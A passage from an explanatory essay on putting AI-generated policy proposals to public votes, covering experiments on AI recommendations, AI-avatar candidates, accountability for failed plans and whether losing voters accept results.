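During the final vote, from 2 to 6 October, the researchers tested how advice affected people's choices. Users could rank up to three of 12 policy areas, and some received a recommendation that the platform presented as coming from an AI. The researchers had picked the recommended area at random, either from those the user had already engaged with or from the rest, so any increase in votes for it couldn't be because the AI had found a better area for the user.

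It would still be unclear whether people had trusted the AI, because any recommendation draws attention to an option. To test this, the trial would need another group that received the same advice from a named person or public body. Galasso and colleagues haven't posted results in the trial registry.

### Candidates with an AI avatar

Votes for candidates who campaign through an AI are even harder to interpret, because voters are also choosing a person. In the British general election of July 2024, the businessman Steve Endacott campaigned in Brighton as "AI Steve", an avatar that discussed policy with voters. He planned to sit in parliament himself if he won, and he received 179 votes.

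Three days later, the engineer Takahiro Anno received about 155,000 votes, just over 2%, in the election for governor of Tokyo. He had used an AI avatar to answer voters' questions. Some of his supporters may have liked the avatar, but others may have wanted a young engineer in office or agreed with his policies. Neither result shows that people would choose an AI's policy over one that officials recommend.

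### Advisory and binding votes

A binding vote has the same legal force whatever the voters' motives. If an AI's housing plan wins, the city has to carry it out, even if most people who voted for it only wanted to embarrass the planning department. The plan's authority comes from the vote, so the AI gains no right to decide anything else.

Voters' motives matter more in an advisory vote, because the council has to decide what to do with the result. If residents liked the location beside the station, the council could adopt that location and have the department correct the costs. If they were angry about the late project, adopting the AI's plan might not address their complaint. If they trusted the AI, the council should check the plan especially carefully, because residents might have supported a much worse plan if the AI had proposed it.

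The council could ask a random sample of voters for their reasons, but people often don't know exactly what influenced them. Running the mock referendum before the real one would give better evidence.

An advisory vote can also become binding in practice. Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union was legally advisory, and the government recommended remaining. But it had promised to carry out the result, and it later did. A city that wants to treat its vote as advice should say so beforehand and explain what would justify departing from the result.

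### Who answers if the plan fails?

If voters choose an AI's plan and it falls short, they could find nobody to hold responsible. Suppose the plan was supposed to deliver 5,000 homes in ten years and the city gets 3,000. The council can say voters chose the plan, the planning department can say it warned them, and the company that developed the model can say it never promised accurate housing forecasts. Each may be partly right, and the AI itself can't be voted out, resign or pay compensation.

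People choose much of what goes into an AI's proposal. In nearly 6,000 simulated discussions, Anthis and colleagues had AI agents argue for the preferences of invented people and agree on a budget. The final budget was closer to a person's preferences when their agent was instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative. The choice of model also affected the outcome. Someone could use settings like these to influence an official-looking AI plan without editing the text.

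A sponsor could also ask an AI for 100 plans and publish the one that suits them. The sponsor would then have made the most important decision, even though the AI wrote the whole plan.

The simplest remedy is to require a named sponsor for any AI proposal on the ballot. The sponsor would publish the model's name, its instructions, the data it used and the number of plans it produced. If the council is the sponsor, voters can remove councillors at the next election. They can't remove a private group, but they can judge its next proposal by how this one turned out. Ordinary citizens' initiatives have the same weakness, although sponsors of an AI proposal can also blame the model.

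The planning department would have some responsibility too, because it would carry out a plan it had opposed. It might do this badly, or critics might accuse it of doing so. Before the vote, the sponsor and the department could each publish forecasts of how many homes the plan would produce each year and at what cost. An independent auditor could compare the forecasts with the results and examine which delays the department could have prevented.

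### What officials can fairly reply

Officials can fairly point out a false figure in the AI's plan, or a cost or group of residents it leaves out. They can ask who instructed the AI and what it was trying to achieve. "A machine wrote it" is a poor objection on its own, because residents learn nothing from it about the station or the park.

Officials could also give the same model the same data but a different goal. Suppose the council told the AI to plan for as many homes as possible, and the department now tells it to protect green space first. If the new plan is close to the department's, then the AI's first plan and the department's differ mainly in their priorities. Residents could choose between those priorities without having to decide whether the AI or the planners are smarter.

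Officials have an interest in defending their own plan, so an independent check may convince more people than their rebuttal. In the Finnish experiment on policy reports, the university's name improved ratings among people who didn't support the government but made no significant difference among those who did. The city could ask university researchers to check both plans and publish the results in the same format. The panellists on *Question Time* looked worse than an AI partly because they avoided questions, so officials should also answer residents' questions directly.

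After an advisory vote, officials could reasonably reject or change the winning plan if they gave public reasons that residents could challenge. If they claimed that an AI had fooled the voters, they would need evidence, such as an important false figure that many voters had believed. The fairest response would then be to correct the figure and hold another vote, because some residents might still prefer the plan.

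### Would the losers accept the result?

A vote settles a dispute only if the losing side accepts the result. Germann (2022) explains in *Scaling up* that people who get the decision they want tend to see the process as fair, however the decision was made. Losers' views are therefore a more useful test of a process.

Letting people take part may not be enough to make them accept a decision. Arnesen found in *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* that people considered a decision much more acceptable when it went their way, while having influence over it generally made no difference. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, people were more satisfied when they took part. These findings seem to conflict, but someone can enjoy a discussion and still object to the decision.

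Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, studied people who lost votes on AI-generated proposals. They asked 181 Americans to vote on three workplace policies, such as a $30 minimum wage. A notice on each proposal said that an AI had generated it from interviews with participants. The researchers showed everyone a result that went against their vote, whatever it was.

Some participants also saw an interactive chart of other people's predicted support for the policy and could hear recordings about their experiences. Among those who hadn't done an AI interview, the chart raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations. It increased willingness to abide by the decision by about half as much, though that estimate is less certain (90% interval 0.04 to 0.64). The chart didn't measurably change support for the policies.

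Other participants had first talked to an AI interviewer for about 45 minutes. The interview made people feel more heard, but the chart then did much less for their trust:

0.71 − 0.53 = 0.18 standard deviations.

Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested in the process and reacted more negatively when they lost. A city that invited residents to explain their views to an AI at length could face the same reaction if it didn't show how it had used what they said.

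The researchers had selected the people in the chart so that their average predicted support matched the result the researchers had fixed in advance. Seeing these people's real experiences made participants trust a decision that no majority had made. A city could use the same method to make a rigged vote look fair, so residents would need public counts and outside checks as well as a good chart.

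In follow-up interviews, 22 participants explained what would make them accept a loss. Some didn't think majority support was enough to justify a decision, and others wanted a chance to protest or revise it. Several compared the process with local elections, where they could see the count and knew which officials were responsible. Participants generally wanted AI to collect and summarize opinions but not make the final decision.

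Every participant saw proposals with an AI's name on them, so the study can't show whether voters find it harder to accept losing to an AI than losing to officials. The mock referendum could test this by announcing a result and then asking voters on the losing side whether the city should carry out the winning plan. If they objected more when the plan had the AI's name on it, the city would have a reason to put a named person in charge of the plan before the vote.
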